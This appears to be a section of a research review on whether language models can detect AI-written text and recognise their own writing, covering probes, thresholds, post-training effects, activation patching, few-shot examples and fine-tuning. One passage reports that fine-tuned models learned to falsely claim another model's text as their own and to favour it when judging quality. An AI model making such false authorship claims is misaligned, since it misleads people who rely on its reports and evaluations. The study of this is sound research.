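Qwen3-8B's answers about Llama's texts would have been more accurate with "yes" and "no" swapped, because it tended to rank texts that called for a "no" above texts that called for a "yes". Swapping would not help a model that always says "no", since it would be right half the time on a balanced set either way. Such a model may rank the texts correctly but have a threshold for "yes" that no text reaches, in which case lowering the threshold would be enough to correct its answers.

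### A threshold beyond all the evidence

One logic test is a clear case of a misplaced threshold. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether conclusions followed from premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

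The model's log-probability of "YES" minus that of "NO" was usually higher when the conclusion was valid, and this score separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. But every score was above zero, the point at which the answer changes, and the mean was 4.6 standard deviations above it. A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.964, so the answer score already contained most of what the probe could find.

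When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold to a value chosen on other problems, accuracy rose to 81.0%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The mean score moved to nearly zero and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. So labelled examples can make a model much more accurate with almost no improvement in its ability to tell the cases apart. An authorship test that reports only accuracy can't rule this out.

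The same study also found a failure that no threshold can correct. When the prompt told models to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03 when the options were listed in one of the two orders. It ranked the invalid conclusion above the valid one in nearly every pair, and correcting the threshold left its accuracy at about 50%.

### Why a bias cannot reverse the order

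Suppose a model gives each text a score for "AI", and b is a bias that it adds to every score. An AI text outranks a human text if

s(AI text) + b > s(human text) + b,

and b cancels out, so the bias leaves the AUC as it was. For the AUC to fall clearly below 0.5, the model must respond to some real difference between the texts and count it as evidence for the wrong side.

Laubrock computes d′ as √2 · z(AUC), so an AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.24 gives about −1.

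Both kinds of failure occurred in his pilot experiment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote German chat messages. They then joined GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in judging whether messages came from a person or an AI and rating their confidence. Across five versions of the prompt, GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Opus at most 14% of its own.

Opus's confidence ratings separated the AI messages from the human ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, even though it seems unable to recognise its own messages as AI text from these answers alone. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold halfway between the two groups would have classified between 64% and 82% of the messages correctly. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34. With a more lenient threshold, it would have labelled a larger share of the human messages as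 AI than of the AI messages.

### Classifiers, probes and answers on the same texts

Laubrock's main study compares trained classifiers, probes and the models' own answers on the same texts. Probes require access to activations, so he used six open-weight models: Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. He tested each one as a base model and after post-training. These models are small, and the pilot gives some reason to expect better answers from larger ones.

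Laubrock used three sets of German texts. The models are unlikely to have seen the human texts in the first two during training, because the chat messages had never appeared in public and the newspaper articles, as far as he knows, were not available in digital form:

- **Chats:** 61 messages that psychology students wrote for the study and 239 by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on the same topics, all cut to 25 words. For some of the AI messages, the prompt included other messages by the same student as a guide to style.
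- **Newspaper segments:** 38 segments of articles by a local journalist and 65 that GPT-5.4 wrote from the same facts.
- **Textbook summaries:** the printed summaries of 119 chapters in German textbooks and a ChatGPT summary of each chapter.

Laubrock can't share any of these texts because of consent, confidentiality and copyright, so other researchers can't repeat the authorship experiments on them. The study is also a preprint by a single author, who ran the analyses with the help of AI coding agents.

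The models had to say in one German word whether a person or an AI had written the text. The answer score was

log P("AI") − log P("human"),

averaged over both orders of the two options. Laubrock fitted probes to the activations at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, and trained other classifiers on word frequencies. He always tested them on texts from different originals, so they couldn't succeed by recognising a topic. The table gives d′, with the range across models in brackets or alone.

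| Method | Chats | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 1.73 | AUC of 0.99 or more | AUC of 0.99 or more |
| Probe (median) | 1.35 (0.95 to 1.80) | 2.66 (1.65 to 3.14) | 3.70 (2.36 to 3.73) |
| Answers, base models | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −0.12 to 1.64 |
| Answers, post-trained models | −0.81 to 0.28 | −1.01 to 0.07 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

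(The highest d′ that these numbers of texts allow is 3.14 for the newspaper segments and 3.73 for the summaries, so Laubrock gives the AUC where a classifier is almost perfect.)

The models' answers were far worse than the probes on every corpus. Qwen3's answers about the newspaper segments were the most strongly reversed, with a d′ of −1.30 in its usual chat format. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.18, meaning it rated the human segment as more AI-like in 82% of pairs. Many models also had a badly placed threshold, and in 23 of the 36 plain-prompt conditions they gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

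However, the probes did no better than counting words. Even a probe on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the network processes it, reached a d′ of 1.48 on the chats. "Encoded" therefore means little more here than that the words of the text can still be recovered from the activations. Since the probes were trained with labels, the model may answer poorly because it hasn't learned which cues point to AI, rather than because its answers can't draw on a classification it has already computed.

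Laubrock also found that, on the chats, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI. But the students used more long words and adjectives than the AI did, because the AI had been told to sound like a friend in a group chat. He suggests that the models apply an outdated stereotype of stiff, formal AI writing, which would resemble GPT-5.3-Codex's error of judging Claude Opus by a habit of Claude Haiku. His data can't test this idea, and OLMo 2 doesn't fit it, since its post-trained version weighted the same cues in the opposite way.

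A rule that works for one kind of text can also fail on another. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chats, the probes separated the two classes but reversed the labels (d′ of about −0.5 for the Gemma and Qwen models). A model can therefore have a d′ below zero because it applies one fixed rule to every text and that rule tends to give the wrong answer on the test texts. It doesn't have to reach the right answer internally and then report the opposite.

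### What post-training changed

Laubrock gave both versions of each model the same prompt and found that post-training lowered sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). Sensitivity fell on average in all six models, though very little in OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. Averaged over this and two other wordings of the prompt, the change was −0.29, but sensitivity fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons.

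The decline after post-training accounts for only a small part of the gap between probes and answers. On the chats, every base model's answers were already at or below chance, while the median probe had a d′ of 1.35.

The developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus released versions from each stage of training. In both models, most of the change came in the first stage, when the model learns to imitate example dialogues. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 in that stage and hardly changed afterwards. Ackerman and Panickssery found that only the post-trained version of Llama could recognise its own writing. Laubrock's models judged text by other AI systems instead, and he considers it possible that post-training improves the first ability and distorts the second.

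If the threshold were the only problem, telling a model what share of the texts came from an AI might help. Laubrock stated shares of 20%, 50% and 80%. An ideal judge adds the log-odds of the stated share to the evidence from the text, so going from 20% to 80% should raise every score by

ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77.

The base models' scores rose by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average. After post-training, five of the six models' scores rose too much, by 3.67 to 10.93, partly because post-training had made their scores more extreme overall. Sensitivity changed by just 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. The information about shares therefore mainly moved the threshold, as signal detection theory predicts, and did not correct the wrong order.

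Labelled examples did improve the ranking. With 16 in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, while two examples hardly helped. Because d′ doesn't depend on the threshold, these gains differ from the recentring that Villuri and colleagues observed. They suggest that the models were partly wrong about what AI text looks like and that examples can correct this. Even with the examples, the post-trained versions of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 still ranked the chats the wrong way round (d′ of −0.27 and −0.17), and in all five comparisons the post-trained model remained worse than its base version.

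### Where the change arises

The base and post-trained versions of a model have the same architecture and start from the same parameters, so researchers can exchange parts between them. Laubrock did this in two ways with OLMo 2 and Apertus, comparing each base model with its fine-tuned version, meaning the model after the first stage of post-training.

The first method, model stitching, combines the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other. On the textbook summaries, the lower layers had more effect on how well the combined model judged, which suggests that post-training changed more than the last steps before the answer. Apertus has 32 layers. With the first 8 from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned version, d′ was 0.59, slightly above the base model's 0.43. Swapping the two sources gave a d′ of −0.50.

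The fine-tuned version scored −0.04 on its own, so the combined model behind that last figure made worse judgements than either model it came from. Stitching can therefore create effects of its own. On a control task that post-training had hardly changed, the combined models stayed close to the originals, but judgements on that task were far from chance, so small disturbances matter less there.

Activation patching is more selective. It runs both versions on the same prompt and replaces one version's activations with the other's, at one layer and only at chosen positions. Laubrock's prompt put the question after the text, so he could replace the activations at the text separately from those at later positions. The table shows d′ for Apertus on the textbook summaries, with activations replaced at layer 16.

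| Version giving the answer | No exchange | Activations at the text exchanged | Activations after the text exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

By the middle of the network, the difference between the two versions is at the positions that hold the question and the cue to answer. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. Most of the effect came from the cue and the last position, and little came from the words of the question. Consistent with this, a probe trained on one version's activations at the text positions worked almost as well on the other version's, but probes transferred this way at the last position lost much of their sensitivity in the upper layers.

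This shows where the difference is but not which computation produced it, because by layer 16 the later positions have already gathered information from the text. In the lower layers of Apertus, exchanging the activations at the text transferred between 22% and 64% of the difference, depending on the layer and direction. In OLMo 2, it transferred none at any layer. So in OLMo 2, post-training left the representation of the text alone and changed only how the model reads it. This is only partly true of Apertus.

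Laubrock also steered models by pushing the activation at the last position in the direction that leads from the average for human text to the average for AI text. In 6 of 17 tests, this moved the answer more than control directions did, and each time it shifted the answer towards "human". He doesn't count this as independent evidence, because activations at the last position already largely determine the answer. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) also found reversed effects. Some directions that detect a concept well suppressed it when added.

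### A judgement that post-training repaired

Laubrock repeated the analysis with publicly available statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," so that others could reproduce it. The models had to say whether each statement was true. This is also a stronger test of whether a model encodes something it doesn't use, because counting words doesn't reveal where Bokaro is.

Probes on the base models separated true from false negated statements perfectly, which gives the maximum d′ of 4.54 for this set. Their d′ stayed at or near this maximum after post-training, but the models' answers varied much more.

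| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

(The two Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False" at all, so their first values are less certain.)

The base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2 answered "False" almost every time, but a threshold can't explain Apertus's negative value. Laubrock trained a further probe on plain statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India." and applied it to the negated ones. In both base models, it ranked them in the reverse of the right order. It apparently detected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". The models' answers may have followed the same signal, though he didn't compare the two for each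 statement. In the fine-tuned models, the probe ranked the negated statements in the right order.

Fine-tuning repaired the two models in different ways. In OLMo 2, replacing the base model's layer-12 activations at the statement with those of the fine-tuned model transferred 82% of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could already use a well-encoded statement, and fine-tuning mainly improved the encoding. In Apertus, the same replacement transferred at most 23%, while replacing the activations at the positions after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. A probe that succeeds both before and after training therefore can't establish that only the readout changed. The answer may depend on a different signal from the one the probe finds in the last position's activations.

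*Decoded but Unused* (Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz) reports a similar fix for moral judgements. In that study, a base model encoded how a prompt framed an event, but the framing affected its verdict only after instruction tuning.

Post-training doesn't always make a model's answers as accurate as the probes. Laubrock tested the same six models on 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Probes separated real from fake reviews with a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0, but the d′ of the models' answers never exceeded 0.86, before or after post-training. The base models mostly judged positive reviews to be genuine and negative ones fake. Post-training largely removed this bias in five of the six models but didn't give them a much better rule for telling real reviews from fake ones.

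The contents of the training data may explain the different outcomes. Laubrock searched the 939,344 dialogues from the first stage of OLMo 2's post-training and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. A search of part of Apertus's data gave a similar result. Keyword searches can miss unusually worded requests, and the comparison is only a correlation, so he also changed the training data.

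### Two thousand labelled news texts

Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 in five ways. Every run used the same 20,000 ordinary dialogues, and four runs added 1,994 judgements of German news texts. The human-written texts came from the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, and Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B wrote the rest. In the first of these four runs, the authorship labels were correct. In the second, the more formal half of the texts was labelled "AI", regardless of who wrote them. In the third, the labels were random, and in the fourth, the judgements were about the text's topic instead of its author. The table shows d′ for the resulting models' answers about authorship.

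| Added judgements | Unseen news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Formal texts labelled "AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Question about the topic | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Correct labels greatly improved the answers on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries, even though the AI texts there came from models that weren't in the training set. Practice at judging texts can't explain the improvement, because random labels and the question about topics didn't produce it. But correct labels also pushed accuracy on the chats below chance.

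The cause seems to be the mismatch between news and chats that Laubrock had already found with probes. The fine-tuned model seems to have learned a rule that works for news but misleads on chats. Laubrock trained a probe on news texts, using the base model's activations before any fine-tuning, and applied it to the 300 chats. It ranked them the wrong way round, with a d′ of −0.44. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model fine-tuned on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the model fine-tuned on random labels.

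Word-frequency classifiers trained on the same news texts also got the chats the wrong way round, so the reversal comes from the texts. But the trained model's answers followed the probe much more closely than these classifiers. When Laubrock held the word-frequency scores constant, the correlation between the answers and the probe was still about 0.6. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have connected the answer to features that the base model already computed, instead of building a new detector from word counts.

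Probes trained on the chats also support this interpretation. They were almost as sensitive after fine-tuning with correct labels (1.32) as before it (1.42), even though the answers had become worse than chance. But the labels may have taught the model which of its existing features go with "AI" in news, so the improvement can't show whether the model had failed to connect the signal to its answer or hadn't known what the signal meant.

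The experiment also does not explain the original decline. OLMo 2's official fine-tuning had lowered its d′ to −0.54 on the newspaper segments and −0.50 on the textbook summaries, but Laubrock's run without added judgements stayed close to the base model. His run used about 2% of the official dialogues and trained a small set of extra weights instead of all the parameters. Repeating it with more of the official data, and leaving out particular kinds of dialogue each time, could show which kinds teach the model to misjudge authorship.

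## What examples, reasoning and fine-tuning recover

OLMo 2 needed nearly 2,000 labelled texts to learn to judge news articles, while GPT-4 improved greatly after eight labelled passages in its prompt. n8programs published the GPT-4 result in June 2026. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, suggested the experiment, and the company supplied the computing credits and dataset. The task was to tell AI text from human text, not to recognise one's own style. But because old and new models received the same question, the experiment helps test whether the question is to blame for poor results.

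### One question for three generations of models

Pangram's dataset matches human passages with AI versions of the same passages. n8programs took 50 of each, turned reasoning off and had the models answer in one word. Without examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored about as well as chance (49% and 52%). Models from 2025 did better (62% for Claude Sonnet 4, 69% for Opus 4 and 71% for GPT-4.1), and by early 2026 models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had passed 90%. With 100 passages, each score has a margin of error of up to ten points, far less than the overall rise.

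At least when the task is to tell its own text from human text, a model that has the ability answers a plain question well. With four labelled examples of each class, even GPT-4 reached 85%. Scores were nearly flat from about GPT-5.1 onwards until GPT-5.5 reached 99%. n8programs therefore attributes the newer models' progress without examples to exposure to AI text rather than greater intelligence.

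Gradual exposure does not easily explain every jump. Qwen's Plus model went from 55% to 83% between two versions released two months apart. Unless the developers collected the data for these versions much more than two months apart, they probably changed something more specific, such as how they selected the data or what they included in post-training.

n8programs then built a harder set from passages that Qwen 3.7 Plus had misjudged twice, 763 from each class. Eight examples of each class raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 86.8% to 96.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 72.9% to 93.8%, so the gap between them shrank from 13.9 points to 2.4. The way n8programs chose the passages may exaggerate the gain, because a model that shares Qwen's misconceptions starts with an unusually low score. Even at its best, GPT-5.5 took 4.59% of the human passages for AI, which is 35 of 763. n8programs considers this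 too many even for casual use, though the rate may be lower on human writing that had not already fooled another model.

Yuan and colleagues ran an independent check in which 15 models, given no examples, judged English texts, mostly of 150 to 300 words, and explained each verdict. The d′ values below are approximate because they are calculated from the average error rates.

| Models judging | AI texts called human | Human texts called AI | d′ |
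|---|---|---|---|
| 2 from 2023 and early 2024 | 82–84% | 13.0% | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 5 from 2024 and 2025 | 40–48% | 36.5% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 8 from 2026 | 6–13% | 3.6% | 2.9 to 3.3 |

The oldest models leaned strongly towards answering "human", but even with the best threshold, their d′ of 0.2 would give an accuracy of only about 54%. The newer models were better at separating the two kinds of text, which supports n8programs' interpretation. But they were also more capable in general, and some may have seen the human texts in training, because those came from a public benchmark.

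Models also show no consistent advantage on their own texts within each generation. Yuan and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on its own texts with its accuracy on texts by other models of its generation. Seven of the 15 differences were statistically significant, with accuracy higher on the model's own texts in four cases and lower in three. The differences ranged from about 6 points higher for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro to about 8 points lower for DeepSeek-V3.

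### When examples and reasoning do not help

Examples had the opposite effect in a benchmark with smaller and older models. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) asked seven models to judge length-matched answers from two collections, one pairing human answers with ChatGPT's and the other with Mistral 7B's. They then repeated the test with labelled examples in the prompt, three for the two smallest models and five for the others. The table gives the AUC without and with examples.

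| Model judging | ChatGPT or human | Mistral or human |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.57 → 0.62 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.52 → 0.48 | 0.52 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.69 → 0.46 | 0.66 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 → 0.50 | 0.75 → 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.81 → 0.67 | 0.81 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.67 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 → 0.72 | 0.91 → 0.78 |

Baidya and colleagues conclude that examples consistently hurt models of every size, but the two smallest models improved in three of four comparisons. The other five models did much worse with examples in every comparison.

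The choice of examples may be responsible. For the larger models, Baidya and colleagues chose training texts that shared distinctive words with the text to be judged. Every question in their data had a human answer and an AI answer, and they split the data into training and test sets by answer, not by question. The closest match for a human answer in the test set could therefore be the AI answer to the same question. A model that copied the label of the most similar example would then usually be wrong, and its AUC would fall below 0.5, as Qwen2.5 14B's did. n8programs drew examples at random and used equal numbers from each class, which is impossible with five examples.

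Reasoning before the answer has a smaller and less consistent effect. On n8programs' hard set, it improved GPT-5.5's accuracy by a few points. Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.2 points without examples and almost nothing with them. AUC fell in six of Baidya and colleagues' ten comparisons, although they credit reasoning with the largest and most consistent gains. Llama 2 13B's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.88 and 0.90, but each collection had only 30 texts. If half of those were written by AI, the margin of error is about 0.13, which is larger than either gain.

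Reasoning can help a model weigh the cues it notices, but it doesn't show which author a cue indicates. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the older model Mixtral 8×22B mentioned coherence or transitions in 83.3% of its explanations when it correctly identified AI text and in 85.6% when it mistook AI text for human. It therefore cited the same cue for both verdicts, though its explanations may not reflect how it reached them.

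Both benchmarks also tested models on their own output. Mistral 7B scored at or below chance when judging the collection it had written. This result from one weak judge can't support Baidya and colleagues' general conclusion that a model cannot reliably detect its own outputs. In Yuan and colleagues' larger comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 was 96.6% accurate when it had written the AI texts itself.

### Long English passages and short German messages

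Results this good seem inconsistent with those for Laubrock's German messages, which GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 mostly judged to be human even when they had written them. One reason for the difference is that Laubrock cut the messages to 25 words, while the English texts were often about 200 words long. If cues were independent, as in the example of the two phrasings, eight times as many words would raise d′ from 1 to 2.8 and AUC from 0.76 to 0.98. The gain would be smaller if cues were correlated.

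The writing instructions also differed. Yuan and colleagues asked for continuous prose on a given topic, which lets an assistant write much as it usually does. Laubrock asked for the tone of a group chat. A model that treats a formal tone as a sign of AI text would misjudge such writing, even if it does well on essays.

In Laubrock's main study, small models also failed on newspaper segments and textbook summaries that a word-frequency classifier separated almost perfectly. Neither length nor disguise explains these failures. Possible causes include the models' size and training, the German language and the unfamiliar human texts. In the pilot, a strict threshold caused part of Opus 4.6's failure.

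The two sets of results therefore agree better than their headline scores suggest, and labelled examples improved answers in most of Laubrock's tests too. Testing the same 2026 models on the English passages cut to 25 words would show how much of the remaining difference comes from length.

### Finding an edit in a story

Most of the texts in these tests came entirely from a person or entirely from a model, but people often combine the two. n8programs cites a small test in which the writer Adam Kucharski had GPT-5.5 "improve" ten of his own stories. The verdict changed from human to AI for five of them.

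In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (2025), Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had a model write a story, had either the same model or a different one change one part of it, and then asked the writer to find the changed part. Across six leading models of the time and 36,000 stories, the writers found it more often than they would have by guessing.

This question avoids two of the problems with "did you write this?". The model must choose a location, so a general tendency to answer "no" doesn't matter. The rest of the story is also a sample of the writer's style, so the model can look for a passage that doesn't match it.

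For the same reason, a model can succeed without knowing its own style, just as a careful reader can notice that a paragraph clashes with the rest of a story without knowing who wrote either. Zhu and colleagues found that edits near the beginning or end were the hardest to locate, which fits this explanation because those edits have less text on one side to clash with. Models also did worse on longer stories, but some of that decline would be expected if longer stories offered more places to choose from.

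Accuracy varied greatly between pairs of models, and one model could find another's edits more easily than the other could find its own. Two comparisons would help interpret these results. If a third model of similar ability located the edits just as well, the writer would have no special advantage. If writers located edits by a copy of themselves almost as often as edits by others, they would be detecting breaks in the story more than another model's style.

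### Fine-tuning on authorship labels

Fine-tuning can give a model many more labelled examples than fit in a prompt. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, which had both been close to chance at recognising their own news summaries. They paired each model's summaries of 500 articles with summaries by a person or another model, and trained the model to pick its own. Both models then exceeded 90% accuracy on new articles. The training also carried over from one news collection to the other.

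Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies of the models to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and two more copies to answer "1" every time or at random. They did this to check whether recognising their own summaries and preferring them still went together in the models after unrelated training, and found that they did. These tasks are less useful for finding out what the models had learned about authorship. They note that a model might recognise its own summaries by their length, in which case training on length would improve recognition without teaching the model anything about authors.

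After fine-tuning, some of the copies also wrote "summaries" that contained only the characters "1" and "2". Because the texts in the test came from the original models, such a copy could be very good at picking out texts as its own even though it could no longer have written them.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* tested whether less training still carries over to other formats. The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models on 80 examples for each kind of task, half of which showed the model's own text. They also trained two of the models to claim a different model's text as their own. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, on formats that each run's training left out, when all the texts were open-ended conversation. The last row shows the change in how often a model chose the text it had learned to claim when asked which of two texts was better.

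| Test | Llama 3.1 8B claims own text | GPT-OSS 20B claims own text | Qwen 3.0 30B claims own text | GPT-OSS 20B claims Qwen 30B's | Qwen 30B claims GPT-OSS 120B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, user's message | +7 | +2 | +56 | +23 | +10 |
| Single, user's message | +13 | −5 | +20 | +23 | +5 |
| Pair, assistant's turn | +7 | +7 | +50 | −1 | +9 |
| Single, assistant's turn | +4 | 0 | +13 | +6 | +7 |
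| "Which is better?" | +31 | +5 | +47 | +52 | +8 |

The training helped Qwen most, while GPT-OSS hardly improved at recognising its own text in other formats. When the researchers trained on one kind of task and tested on another, accuracy rose on average. Qwen's accuracy rose by 33 points on programming, although the researchers report a weaker or negative effect for that task, and fell by 17 points on summaries and 28 on sensitive questions. A rule learned from another kind of text may have replaced one that had worked better on summaries and sensitive questions.

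Fine-tuning also taught a model to claim another model's text. After training on conversations, Qwen claimed GPT-OSS 120B's answers to sensitive questions 95 percentage points more often. GPT-OSS 120B refuses most of those questions, so its answers were probably easy to recognize, and the training changed which answers Qwen claimed. A fine-tuned model's claim to have written a text is evidence about its training labels, which may be false.

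The last row of the table raises another problem. The models' learned preference for their assigned text depended partly on being asked about authorship, but they also chose that text more often when asked about quality. They may have learned to pick a style whenever they see two texts. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* found a similar shift when the trained models ranked answers to everyday instructions. After learning to claim Qwen's text, GPT-OSS 20B placed Qwen's answers 1.14 ranks higher. Asking "which of these did the other model write?" would test this directly, because a model should switch to the other text only if it has learned about authorship.

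### What a gain from labels can mean

A model may improve after seeing labels because they connect a signal it already had for its own text to the right answer. It may instead have been able to tell the styles apart but not match them to the labels until it saw labeled examples. Or the labels may have taught it a distinction it could not make before, as they teach a trained classifier. All three would raise accuracy on new texts, but they differ in how fast accuracy would rise and which models would improve.

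| Control | Stored signal about itself | Missing link between style and label | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach the model to claim another author's text | Needs fewer examples for its own text | Needs similar numbers for equally familiar styles | Needs similar numbers for equally distinctive styles |
| Give the same examples to another model of similar ability | The author of the texts learns faster | Similar speed if both can tell the styles apart | Similar speed |
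| Train a word-frequency classifier on the same examples | Language model far ahead when examples are few | Language model far ahead when examples are few | Smaller difference |

The least likely explanation is that GPT-4 learned a new classifier from the eight passages. Eight is very few, and Sun and colleagues' classifier learned little from ten, though its task was harder. GPT-4 probably already computed features that separate human from AI text, as Llama-3-8B did in Quaremba and colleagues' study.

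Reversing the labels in GPT-4's examples could show whether it could also tell which style was which without them. If it scored far below 50%, it would be taking the labels from the examples. To keep scoring above 50%, it would have to rely on information it already had. Testing random labels would also help, because any improvement they produced would come from practice with the format or a change of threshold.

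Fine-tuning supplies enough labelled examples that a model could plausibly learn a new classifier from them. Barkhordar and Thapa's simple classifier did well on code with fewer labelled examples than Panickssery and colleagues used, so GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could have reached 90% in the latter study without any stored knowledge of their own style. Testing a fine-tuned model on authors absent from its training would help show whether it had such knowledge, because a classifier that has learned to spot one competitor may fail against another.

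The runs in which models learned to claim another model's text come closest to the first control in the table, but their results differ by model. With pairs in the user's message, GPT-OSS gained 23 points when learning to claim Qwen's text and only 2 when learning to claim its own. Qwen gained 10 points when learning to claim another model's text and 56 when learning to claim its own. These gains are not comparable, because a model that already claims its own text has little room to improve at that task and much more room to improve at claiming another's. The competing models also differed. A clean comparison would start both tasks at the same accuracy, use texts from the same two models and count the examples needed to reach, say, 80% accuracy.

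The second control could compare the base and chat versions of one model. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B recognised its own writing only after post-training. Researchers could fine-tune both versions on the same labelled texts by the chat version. If post-training left a stored signal, the chat version should learn faster. It might also learn faster because it follows instructions better, so researchers could repeat the test with labelled texts by an unrelated model. A stored signal should give the chat version a clear lead on its own texts and little or none on the other model's.
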